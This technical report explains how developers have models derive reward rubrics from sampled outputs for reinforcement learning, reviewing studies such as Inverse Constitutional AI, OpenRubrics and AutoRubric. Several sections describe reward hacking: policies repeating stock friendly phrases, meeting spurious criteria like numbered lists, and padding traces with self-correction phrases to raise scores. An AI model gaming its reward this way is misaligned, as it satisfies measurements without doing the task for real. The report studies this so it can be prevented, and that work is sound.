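# Deriving reward and reasoning criteria from a model's own outputs

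## What reward criteria are and why models are used to write them

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For a maths problem with a known answer, a short program can score the output by comparing the model's answer with the correct one. No such program exists for medical advice or an essay, so developers often score the output against a written list of criteria. People wrote the early lists by hand. More recently, developers have had a model read a batch of outputs, often from the model being trained, and propose the criteria.

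*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that companies now use rubric-like criteria in production training and data pipelines, though the companies often document this only partly.

### How a reward changes a model

The model being trained is called the policy. A rollout is one complete output from the policy for a given prompt. The policy picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different rollouts. On reasoning tasks, a rollout usually starts with written steps before the final answer. These steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

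The simplest reward, called an outcome reward, depends only on the final answer and is typically 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, adding only a reward for correct formatting. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's first-attempt score on a set of problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

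DeepSeek used an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), on which many experiments with written criteria also rely. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G rollouts and gives each one a reward r. It then computes an advantage for each rollout, which measures how far that rollout stands above or below its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

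Suppose the policy attempts a problem four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every word in the correct attempt and lowers the probability of the words in the others, in proportion to these advantages. Training limits these changes by capping how much one update can gain from shifting the probabilities and by penalizing the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. R1-Zero's training used groups of 16 attempts per problem.

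Only reward differences within the group matter. If all four attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) traces stalled GRPO training to such problems.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. Some researchers leave it out for this reason, but that weakens the signal from hard problems that only one rollout solves. In the example above, the one successful rollout would have an advantage of 0.75 instead of 1.73.

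### What an outcome reward misses

An outcome reward scores only the final answer, so two reasoning traces that end in the same correct number earn the same reward even if one contradicts its own working. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a geometry problem. GRPO makes the faulty steps in a rewarded trace more likely along with the sound ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a single verdict at the end of a long trace is too sparse a signal to improve the intermediate steps.

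The larger limit of outcome rewards is that they need an answer to check against, which open-ended tasks such as creative writing lack. Developers traditionally handled these tasks with a reward model, a second network trained on human choices between pairs of outputs to predict a score for any new output. It combines every aspect of quality into one number, so the score doesn't show which qualities it reflects. Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that such models can overfit to features like length and formatting. DeepSeek didn't use reward models to train R1-Zero because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale runs.

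### Rubrics, judges and scores

A rubric replaces the single opaque number with a weighted list of criteria. Each criterion is one checkable statement about an output, such as "states the units of the result". A judge, which is usually another language model, reads the rollout and decides whether it meets each criterion; some papers call the judge a verifier or a grader. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

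$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. For example, a user has burnt a hand on a pan and asks what to do. The policy outputs, "Hold it under cool running water for twenty minutes, then cover it loosely with cling film."

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to cool the burn under running water | 5 | Yes |
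| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | No |
| Avoids recommending ice or butter | 2 | Yes |

The score is (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Another rollout that also explained when to see a doctor would score 1.0, and GRPO would push the policy towards it. If all the criteria have equal weight, the score is the fraction of criteria met, which is the version *RubricArmor* (2026) uses. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an outcome reward is a rubric with a single criterion, "the final answer is correct".

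The formula's score is only as accurate as the judge's decisions. Wolfe lists several known biases of model judges: they tend to favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves, and they struggle to grade problems they cannot solve. Narrow yes-or-no criteria leave less room for these biases than asking for an overall mark out of ten, but do not remove them.

### From hand-written to derived criteria

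*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced an early and influential set of written criteria. It used 16 principles about harmlessness, which the researchers say they chose ad hoc for research purposes. One principle was to pick whichever answer sounded more like "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person". For each pair of responses to a harmful prompt, a model picked the better one according to a randomly drawn principle. A reward model was trained on these choices, and the policy was then trained against the reward model. Earlier projects had used tens of thousands of human labels for this work. But the principles were the same for every prompt, so they couldn't include details specific to one question, such as cool running water for a burn.

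HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, instead used a separate rubric for each conversation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. *PRBench* (2025) did something similar for professional work in law and finance. Its experts gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10, so that a criterion describing a fault could subtract points.

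Chen and colleagues call the cost of this route prohibitive, and a clinical study supports them. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics for notes that an AI system drafts from patient visits. A rubric passed only if the judge, using it, scored the clinician's favourite note above the least favourite one across three repeated runs. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Rubrics from a language model cost roughly a thousandth as much. The study comes largely from Canvas Medical, which makes the note-writing system. It is good evidence that model-written criteria are cheap, but the model wrote its rubrics from the patient's case without reading any of the notes, so the study provides little evidence about criteria that a model takes from outputs.

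A model can write reward criteria from the prompt alone, from a reference answer, or after reading sampled outputs. This report calls the last kind derived criteria.

A second reason to have a model write criteria is coverage. For the two datasets in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), people wrote an average of 10.4 criteria per everyday prompt and 18.0 per expert science prompt. Training sets often hold tens of thousands of prompts. At ten criteria each, 20,000 prompts would need 200,000 criteria, about four times the number HealthBench's physicians wrote. Gunjal and colleagues found that a short generic list, which would save this labour, misses what particular prompts require. Even with enough writers, criteria written in advance rely on guesses about which mistakes the policy will make, whereas sampled outputs show the actual mistakes.

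The third reason is that the outputs change during training. Suppose that after a few hundred updates every rollout about burns recommends cool running water. The criterion is still true and important, but it now adds 5 of the 10 points to every rollout in the group. The group mean rises by the same amount, so the criterion no longer affects the advantage. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, call a criterion saturated when every current rollout meets it in full, so that it no longer separates better rollouts from worse ones. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that when all the rollouts in a group received the same reward, the cause was almost always a rubric that they all passed, rather than one that they all failed. A model that reads fresh outputs can respond by proposing harder criteria, which a list written before training cannot do.

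### The sequence of steps

The methods for deriving criteria differ in many details, but they follow a common sequence:

1. **Sample.** The developer collects several outputs for each prompt, from the current policy, an earlier version of it or other models.
2. **Propose.** A model reads the outputs and writes candidate criteria. Chen and colleagues find methods that look for steps shared by successful traces, for differences between preferred and rejected answers, and for recurring errors in failed ones.
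3. **Filter.** The developer discards weak candidates. Common grounds are that a criterion duplicates another, that it ranks a worse output above a better one, or that all outputs score the same on it.
4. **Score.** A judge checks each new rollout against the surviving criteria, and the formula above turns its decisions into a reward. On tasks with a known answer, developers can add the outcome reward to it.
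5. **Train.** GRPO or a similar algorithm updates the policy.
6. **Repeat, in some methods.** The developer samples from the updated policy and revises the criteria.

Tian and colleagues use a model both to write criteria and to replace them while training a small model to write video scripts. Before training, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reads scripts sampled from the untrained policy and writes a rubric for each request. During training, a judge scores every script in the group on every criterion. When all the scripts earn full marks on a criterion, it becomes eligible for replacement. GPT-5.4 then compares the scripts, looks for a difference in quality that the remaining criteria don't capture, and writes a new criterion for it. The judge rescores the same scripts before the policy updates. Criteria on which every script scores badly stay in place because they may mark a requirement that the policy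 has yet to learn, even though they also cancel out of the advantage when the scores are identical.

### Spurious criteria and reward hacking

A model that derives criteria from a sample of outputs may propose spurious ones, which describe features that the good outputs share but that don't make them good. Suppose the better answers about burns in the sample happen to use numbered steps. The model might then propose the criterion "presents the advice as a numbered list". A filter that only tests whether a criterion separates good from bad outputs in that same sample would not remove it.

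Reward hacking occurs in the training that follows, when the policy raises its measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. When Bai and colleagues trained too long against their principles, the model began to answer most harmful prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The principle favouring polite and friendly answers was not spurious, but the policy had learned an easy way to look friendly, and the reward model kept rewarding it. A spurious criterion makes reward hacking easier still, because the policy can meet it without fooling the judge. For example, the policy can number its advice about the burn and so meet the criterion without changing the quality of the advice.

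## Studies that extract criteria from stored outputs

Researchers have extracted a criterion from real human choices that closely resembles the hypothetical numbered-list criterion in the burn example. They gave a model a fixed set of stored outputs and asked it what separated the preferred ones from the rest. The policy does not change during this kind of work, so researchers can inspect, test and discard criteria before using any as a reward. Some studies start from reasoning traces, and others from pairs of outputs in which a person or a model has preferred one.

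### Sorting reasoning traces by strategy

In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) aimed to describe how models reason without fixing the categories in advance. They collected reasoning traces from three open models on three test sets: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) and MATH-500 (mathematics). They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify criteria on which the traces differed, each with two opposing strategies, such as "top-down" and "bottom-up" for the criterion "analytical perspective". This produced 4,057 criteria, many of them near-duplicates.

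To merge the duplicates, the researchers used an embedding model to turn each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then grouped the closest criteria and merged those groups into larger ones. The researchers stopped at six clusters based on the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. They kept the criterion closest to the middle of each cluster, and GPT-4o wrote a description of that criterion's two sides.

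| Criterion | One pattern | Opposite pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical perspective | Top-down | Bottom-up |
| Scope of approach | Focused | Broad |
| Reasoning type | Inductive | Deductive |
| Idea development | Sequential | Parallel |
| Verification focus | Data-driven | Hypothesis-driven |
| Clarification approach | Iterative | Immediate |

Finally, GPT-4o read every trace again and decided which side it fell on for each of the six criteria.

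Human annotators found the results of the various stages reasonable in 92–97% of cases, compared with only 51% for analyses based on four behaviours that earlier researchers had defined by hand, such as backtracking. But the annotators judged whether the descriptions were plausible, and the procedure up to this point doesn't use the correct answers. The procedure is also very coarse. The average cluster absorbed nearly 700 criteria, so one as specific as "states the units of the result" would probably not survive. When the researchers picked each cluster's representative by different rules, five of the six criteria stayed the same, but "clarification approach" changed to "computation style" or "clarity on steps".

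*Learning How to Cube* (2026), a study of language models working on logical satisfiability problems, gives another reason for caution. A judge sorted the models' traces into twelve strategies. To check whether these labels reflected real differences, the researchers clustered 2,000 traces by the words and word pairs they contained. The best silhouette score was 0.088, whereas well-separated clusters typically score above 0.5. This does not prove that the labels were wrong, since two strategies can share a vocabulary, but it shows that a model can assign distinct strategy names to traces whose wording does not form distinct clusters.

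### Predicting and steering accuracy

Lee and colleagues next calculated how often traces with each pattern ended in a correct answer. Traces with broad, top-down or immediate reasoning were correct more often across the test sets. The researchers repeated the procedure on two safety tests, XSTest and WildGuard, and found different criteria, such as whether a response takes a "preventive" or a "risk-engaging" approach. They then prompted the models to follow the more successful patterns.

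The best pattern may differ between questions, so the researchers also trained classifiers to predict it from the question. The classifiers were right 70.3–84.3% of the time when trained and tested on the same benchmark, and 66.2–80.1% on a benchmark left out of training. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GPQA-Diamond and of safe responses on the other two tests.

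| Test set | No instruction | Best patterns for the whole set | Patterns predicted per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 72.7 | 79.1 | 81.0 |
| XSTest | 91.1 | 94.0 | 95.5 |
| WildGuard | 89.1 | 92.9 | 95.4 |

However, the researchers gave these instructions only on questions that the models had first answered wrongly or unsafely, and then counted the corrected answers together with those that were already good. An instruction that would have spoiled a good answer therefore could not lower the score. The results for the retried questions alone are more informative. Depending on the benchmark, the models succeeded on 10.1–46.7% of these questions with no instruction, 12.5–46.8% with random patterns, 14.3–64.2% with the best patterns for the whole set, and 17.5–68.5% with patterns predicted for each question. So some of the recovery came from trying again, but the choice of pattern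 added to it, especially on the safety tests.

A model's training also affects which patterns its traces contain. Lee and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with an outcome reward on the same maths problems, in multiple-choice or free-form versions. The free-form model's answers contained "wait" an average of 8.76 times, against 1.89 for the multiple-choice model. Changing the format shifted the patterns by up to 1.5 standard deviations, and changing the subject by less than 0.2. A criterion taken from one model's traces may therefore reflect the format of its training questions more than good reasoning.

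### Principles that explain a set of preferences

Pairs of outputs bring a judgement of quality into the extraction itself, because the model knows which output won. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, introduced an early version of this approach. It reverses Constitutional AI: Findeis and colleagues start with the choices and look for principles that would reproduce them. Formally, they want the list of principles c that solves

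$$\max_c \; \mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

p_o stands for the original choices, p_M(c) for the choices model M makes when it follows c, and n for the maximum number of principles. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match.

Searching every possible list of principles is impossible, so the method proposes candidates and tests them. A model reads one pair of outputs at a time and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". An algorithm clusters similar principles and keeps one from each cluster. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair and judges which output it favors, or whether it is irrelevant. The method discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs or that do not improve agreement with the choices, and ranks the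 rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones.

A model may agree with human choices regardless of the principles it is given, because it already has similar preferences. To rule this out, Findeis and colleagues reversed the human labels in the AlpacaEval dataset. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With principles extracted from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the choices in 65 new pairs. When the researchers removed the testing and filtering steps, the extracted principles did no better than chance on labels that went against the model's preferences.

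The researchers also used the method to look for biases. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate and test 400 principles on 1,000 pairs, then picked suspicious ones to check on about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. Where it applied, the principle of selecting the response that "provides a numbered list format" matched the human choice 73.4% of the time in AlpacaEval, 71.6% in PRISM and 62.3% in Chatbot Arena. Selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to almost every pair in PRISM and Chatbot Arena and matched about 57% of the human choices.

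These principles matched the labels across thousands of pairs because people did tend to choose such answers. More data would therefore not remove them, whereas it could remove ones that matched by chance in a small sample. Findeis and colleagues point out that the method cannot show why people chose as they did, and that several different lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well. People may have liked the numbering itself, or the numbered answers may also have been better organized, in which case the numbering criterion would be spurious.

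### Rubrics from a preferred and a rejected answer

Inverse Constitutional AI produces one list for a whole dataset. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, a project first released in October 2025, instead have a model write a rubric for each prompt. They call the method contrastive rubric generation. The model receives the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, and follows three instructions:

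1. List every explicit requirement in the prompt as a "hard rule".
2. Note the specific ways in which the preferred answer is better.
3. Turn each of these observations into a general "principle" that does not mention the topic.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a burnt hand. The preferred answer recommends cool running water, and the rejected one recommends ice. The prompt contains no explicit requirements, so there are no hard rules. The model identifies that only the preferred answer gives the right treatment, then has to turn that difference into a general criterion. It might write "The response gives accurate and safe instructions", since a criterion that mentioned water or ice would be invalid. Generalizing makes criteria reusable, but it removes the detail that a judge with little medical knowledge would need most.

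The researchers trained a smaller model on the extracted rubrics so that it could write new ones from the prompt alone. In a published example, the prompt asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The preferred answer is a single paragraph about a powerful woman with piercing eyes. The rejected answer describes a fierce young woman, but then breaks into further paragraphs and includes a stray quiz question. The trained model wrote eight criteria:

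- **Hard rules:** describes a vivid and unique character; uses strong imagery and creative language; has fewer than two paragraphs.
- **Principles:** uses sensory-rich language; uses original expressions; keeps a consistent tone; stays cohesive and focused; avoids unnecessary elaboration.

With this rubric, the project's judge chose the preferred answer because the other one broke the paragraph limit, a criterion taken directly from the prompt. Without the rubric, two other judge models chose the rejected answer for its detail and vividness. Several of the other criteria overlap, and both answers could plausibly meet many of them.

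Liu and colleagues filter the extracted rubrics before using them for training. A model sees the two answers and the rubric and predicts which answer won. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the rubric. When a prompt has more than two ranked answers, the rubric must lead to the right prediction for at least half of the possible pairs, and they keep only the correctly predicted pairs. *CDRRM* (2026) applies the same test, but a model first profiles each answer, and the rubric then has to explain the differences between the two profiles.

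This filter is weaker than the one in Inverse Constitutional AI, which tests every principle separately on many pairs. OpenRubrics tests the whole rubric at once, usually on the single pair from which the model derived it, so a spurious criterion can survive alongside a useful one. A worthless rubric would pass half the time if the judge guessed at random, and nearly always if the judge could already recognize the better answer. For the science and medical data, the researchers used existing reward models instead of people to decide which answer was better, so those rubrics partly reflect those models' preferences.

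The OpenRubrics judge averaged 70.1% on tests of how well it predicts preferences, against 61.7% for the best competitor of similar size. The researchers also used the judge to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on pairs of outputs, which raised the policy's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 77.3 to 79.5. Training with an ordinary reward model gave 76.0, and a rival method that has a model write checklists from the prompt gave 78.6. Even if the contrast between answers accounted for the whole 0.9-point advantage over the checklists, that would be a small gain for the extra step.

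### Repairing rubrics that fail the test

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the contrastive approach to image generation and editing, and tries to repair failed rubrics before discarding them. A model that can read images is given a prompt, a preferred image and a rejected one, and writes a rubric explaining the preference. A separate model call checks whether the rubric leads to choosing the preferred image. If not, the first model uses the criticism to revise the rubric, up to five times. Another call then combines the rubrics that pass into one for the whole task. About 100 pairs were enough to build the combined rubric.

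About 87% of the rubrics passed the first check, and the researchers eventually discarded fewer than 4%. The low discard rate is weak evidence of quality because, with one initial check and five more after revisions, a judge that flipped a coin each time would reject a worthless rubric only 1.6% of the time. The 87% pass rate is more informative, but it needs to be compared with how well a judge does without a rubric. On one set of human preferences, GPT-5 alone picked the preferred image 72.4% of the time.

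Accuracy on new pairs is a better test, and rubrics improved it by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points for three judges across four sets of preferences. They did much less to correct a bias towards whichever image came first. Without rubrics, the smallest judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right 84.5% of the time with the images in their original order and 49.9% with the order reversed. Model-written rubrics narrowed this gap from 34.6 points to 31.6. Adding a few human-chosen examples, with reasons for each preference, narrowed it to 10.3. After an image generator was trained with the rubrics, its score on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects, rose from 0.66 to 0.80. This compares the generator before and after training, so it does not separate the effect of the rubrics from that of training on the judge's choices.

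### Testing whether a feature causes success

Stored outputs can show that a feature accompanies success. Rewarding that feature makes the policy produce it more often, but this helps only if the feature contributes to good outputs or if the policy can't easily produce the feature without producing a good output. Researchers therefore need to change the feature and see whether the results change too.

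Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, did this for reasoning traces. The researchers, most of them at Meta, chose the features themselves instead of having a model propose them, but derived criteria need the same kind of test. They studied ten models on maths and science questions, with 16 traces per question, and measured three features:

- **Length:** the number of characters in the trace.
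- **Review ratio:** the share of the trace spent checking or restating earlier work. A judge labelled each passage, and agreed with human labels 90% of the time.
- **Failed-step fraction:** the share of steps that belong to abandoned lines of reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew each trace as a graph and marked these steps.

Hard questions tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers, so length would look harmful in a simple comparison even if it had no effect. Feng and colleagues removed this distortion by comparing traces only with others for the same question:

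$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(x_{qi} - \bar{x}_q,\; y_{qi} - \bar{y}_q\big)$$

Here, x is the feature's value for trace i on question q, y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and the bars mark averages for the question. As in GRPO, questions on which every attempt gets the same result provide no information, so the researchers left them out.

For most models, shorter traces and traces with less review were more often correct, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on maths when it reviewed more. The failed-step fraction was the most consistent predictor of correctness. A lower fraction went with higher accuracy in all ten models, on both maths and science.

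*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict the result on review. Its researchers labelled the steps in 500 traces from five models and used a regression to predict which answers were correct. Moving from reading the problem to checking, or from the answer to checking, was associated with correct answers. Going back to reread the problem in the middle of the work was associated with incorrect ones. The two results could both be true if a few well-placed checks help while long stretches of review are a sign that the model is struggling. But Feng and colleagues also examined where review occurred in the trace, and found no relationship with accuracy that held across models. A developer who turned either correlation directly into a criterion could reward more checking or less, depending on the study they used.

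Feng and colleagues then tried two interventions. In the first, they sampled 64 traces per problem from a model and used each feature separately to select one. On the 2025 AIME, picking the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% over a random pick, and selecting by length or review ratio generally helped less. The researchers call this causal evidence, but selection doesn't change the traces. The result shows that the failed-step fraction can identify good traces, which it could also do if it were only strongly correlated with accuracy.

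The other intervention changed the traces themselves. The researchers took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and found the first and last abandoned branches in each. They cut the trace off just after or just before the branch, or replaced the branch with a short summary. The model then continued from each version eight times. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer.

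| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Removing the branch helped in every case, even though the model had already abandoned it. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt continues to bias the reasoning that follows. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but the improvement could also have another cause. All the traces had ended in wrong answers, and removing a branch also returns the model to an earlier point, perhaps before its decisive mistake. None of the three versions removes an equally long stretch of sound reasoning for comparison. The summaries partly address this, because they tell the model what it tried without the full text, and they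 preserved most of the gain in three of the four cases.

Feng and colleagues leave the effects of training to future work. Even a flawless editing experiment would not show what happens when the failed-step fraction becomes a reward, because deleting a failed branch from a finished trace is different from training a policy to produce fewer failed branches. The policy could lower its failed-step fraction by finding the right approach sooner or by continuing with a wrong one. In their labelling, a step counts as failed only if the model abandons that line of reasoning, so a trace that follows a mistaken idea through to a wrong answer can have a failed-step fraction of zero.

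## Training experiments where the final answer can be checked

Training a policy on a derived criterion is the only way to find out whether it works as a reward. Researchers have often started with maths problems because the answers are known. They can use the answers to separate correct traces from wrong ones before a model derives criteria from the traces, and to measure after training whether the policy solves more problems.

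Jia and colleagues derive their criteria from the steps that successful traces share. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) derive theirs from the errors in failed traces. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) let a model propose criteria and keep those that correct traces meet more often than wrong ones.

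### Shared steps of successful traces

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, on about 39,000 problems with pictures, such as geometry diagrams. Their method, AutoRubric, builds the rubrics before the main training run:

1. Train the model on the problems for one full pass with an ordinary outcome reward.
2. Sample eight traces per problem from this partly trained model.
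3. Discard the traces with wrong answers, and continue only if at least four traces remain.
4. Have gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that reads only text, compare the remaining traces and write their shared steps as a list of checkpoints.

This produced rubrics for 26,144 problems, or 67% of the training set, averaging 3.5 checkpoints each. The four-trace rule excludes problems that the model rarely solved, so the policy learns only from the outcome reward on the problems that are hardest for it.

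During training, a smaller text-only judge checks each new trace against the checkpoints. It doesn't need the picture because the checkpoints already state what a sound trace should contain. The full reward combines the outcome reward with the share of checkpoints met:

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{answer}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{rubric}}$$

The constant λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the outcome reward and the rubric score. For example, one problem asks how many rhombuses make up a telescopic door 8.0 units wide if each rhombus has sides of 0.4 units. One trace divides 8.0 by 0.4 and answers 20. Another halves 20 to 10, adds 1 to get 11, and then gives 20 as its answer. Suppose λ is 0.7, and the first trace meets all four checkpoints while the second meets only one. Their rewards are 1.0 and 0.775, whereas an outcome reward alone would give both 1. GRPO can therefore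 learn from a group in which every answer is correct, as long as the rubric scores differ.

The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. Standard accuracy is the percentage of final answers that are correct. Strict accuracy counts a correct answer only if a separate judge finds that it matches the conclusion of the reasoning. The table gives averages over five test sets.

| Reward | Standard accuracy | Strict accuracy |
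|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0 | 45.2 |
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 47.1 |
| Outcome and a judge without a rubric | 53.1 | 49.4 |
| Outcome and rubric | 55.3 | 53.2 |

Adding the rubrics to the outcome reward raised standard accuracy by 1.5 points and strict accuracy by 6.1 points, so most of the benefit was a reduction in answers that contradicted their own working. Rubrics on only 20% of the problems improved results, and results kept improving as coverage rose to 67%, which makes it more likely that the rubrics themselves caused the gain. Each training step took about 40% longer because of the judge.

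A trace with a faulty step still passes the strict accuracy test if its reasoning concludes with the number in the final answer. The rubrics also train fairly directly for this agreement between reasoning and answer, since a checkpoint may cover the last calculation. Jia and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rate samples of traces for calculation errors, unexplained jumps and poor logical connections. The policy trained with rubrics scored higher than the one trained on outcomes alone, and its score improved during training while the other's stayed flat or fell slightly.

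### Whether shared steps cause correct answers

AutoRubric's premise is that a step found in many correct traces is "likely to represent a causally essential component of the reasoning process". But the traces all come from the same policy, so a step may be common only because the policy habitually takes it. If the policy nearly always starts by listing the given quantities, this step will appear in most correct traces and most wrong ones. AutoRubric discards the wrong traces before the comparison, so it cannot detect that the step makes no difference.

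Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much individual reasoning steps affect a model's answer. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered too, then averaged the size of the two effects. On a standard set of maths problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 had almost no effect, scoring 0.005 or less on a scale that runs to 1, compared with nearly 60% for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, which are natural candidates for checkpoints.

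Zhao and colleagues' result shows that a step's presence in correct traces is weak evidence that it produced the answers. It doesn't show that AutoRubric's checkpoints are useless, because they did not examine which steps recur across traces, and a proof may need a step even if the model can reach the answer without writing it down. Sampling many continuations with and without the step would test its effect more directly, and this approach can also supply step scores without written criteria.

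Comparing several traces removes occasional errors, but not those the policy makes regularly. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge check every step in about 1,000 maths solutions from Qwen3-8B. Of the 388 solutions with correct answers, half contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of all their steps were wrong.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 32 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model trained with an outcome reward had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with valid reasoning. Across a wider set of problems, they identified six kinds of unsound reasoning that led to correct answers. In some traces, the model tested a rule on a few cases and declared it true for all. In others, it divided by a quantity without checking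 that the quantity was not zero. In what the researchers call miracle steps, the correct answer appeared after a confused passage with no derivation. AutoRubric's four-trace rule would probably exclude many of the 32 problems, but for any it kept, the shared steps would come entirely from unsound traces.

To guard against such errors, Jia and colleagues give gpt-oss-120b the correct answer and tell it to verify each calculation and leave out wrong ones, even if several traces contain them. This safeguard depends on the larger model's knowledge of maths, not on how often a calculation recurs across traces. However, gpt-oss-120b can't see the pictures, so it can't easily notice when every trace has misread the same diagram. Two graduate students rated 100 of the resulting rubrics for relevance and correctness and gave them an average of 4.18 out of 5.

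The training experiment compares training with rubrics to training without them. It does not test shared steps against steps from a single correct trace, or against checkpoints that gpt-oss-120b might write from the problem and answer alone. The results are therefore good evidence that checkpoints specific to each problem help, but much weaker evidence that recurrence is the right way to choose them.

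### Correct steps and mistakes compared

Xie and colleagues sample several solutions per problem from GPT-5, sort them by whether the answer is correct, and have GPT-5 write criteria based on the differences between the correct and incorrect solutions. The criteria cover required steps, mistakes to avoid, and optional bonuses for elegant methods. For example, one problem gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). The required steps include multiplying the two equations to get 12 and expanding the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), which leads to the answer 10. The listed mistake is losing the 2 in that expansion.

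The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, with extended thinking turned off, on each kind of criterion separately and on all three together. They also compared two ways of using the criteria. In the usual method, every word in a trace gets the same rubric score. In the researchers' method, the judge names the step each criterion applies to, and the resulting reward affects only the words in that step. Training without criteria gave an average accuracy of 67.3% on six maths tests.

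| Criteria used | One score per trace | Separate score for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Required steps | 68.5 | 71.4 |
| Mistakes | 67.7 | 72.0 |
| Bonuses | 68.0 | 70.9 |
| All three | 69.0 | 72.5 |

Criteria describing mistakes worked about as well as criteria describing required steps. How the criteria were applied mattered more. Compared with training without criteria, the full set added only 1.7 points when each trace received a single score, but 5.2 points when each step received its own. A single score, like an outcome reward, also rewards the wrong steps in a good trace.

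The single score also changed how the policy wrote. On the 2025 AIME, its traces averaged 25.4 self-correction phrases, compared with 0.9 before training and 14.8 with separate scores. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning that visible checking raises its score. Some of the checking may have been useful, because accuracy also rose and the share of traces stuck in repetitive loops fell from 56.8% to 48.1%, though it fell further with separate scores, to 26.5%.

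### Error lists from failed traces

AutoRubric and the step-by-step method add the rubric score to an outcome reward, so they need the correct answer to every training problem. Weir and colleagues wanted to train a policy on problems for which few correct answers are available. They use correct answers to build a list of errors from a limited number of wrong traces, then train the policy with that list as the only source of reward.

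To build the list, a model reads each wrong trace together with the problem and its correct solution, and identifies errors likely to have made the answer wrong. Each entry has three parts:

- **Description:** a statement of the error in fewer than 25 words.
- **Keyword:** a broad label for the kind of trace in which the error could occur.
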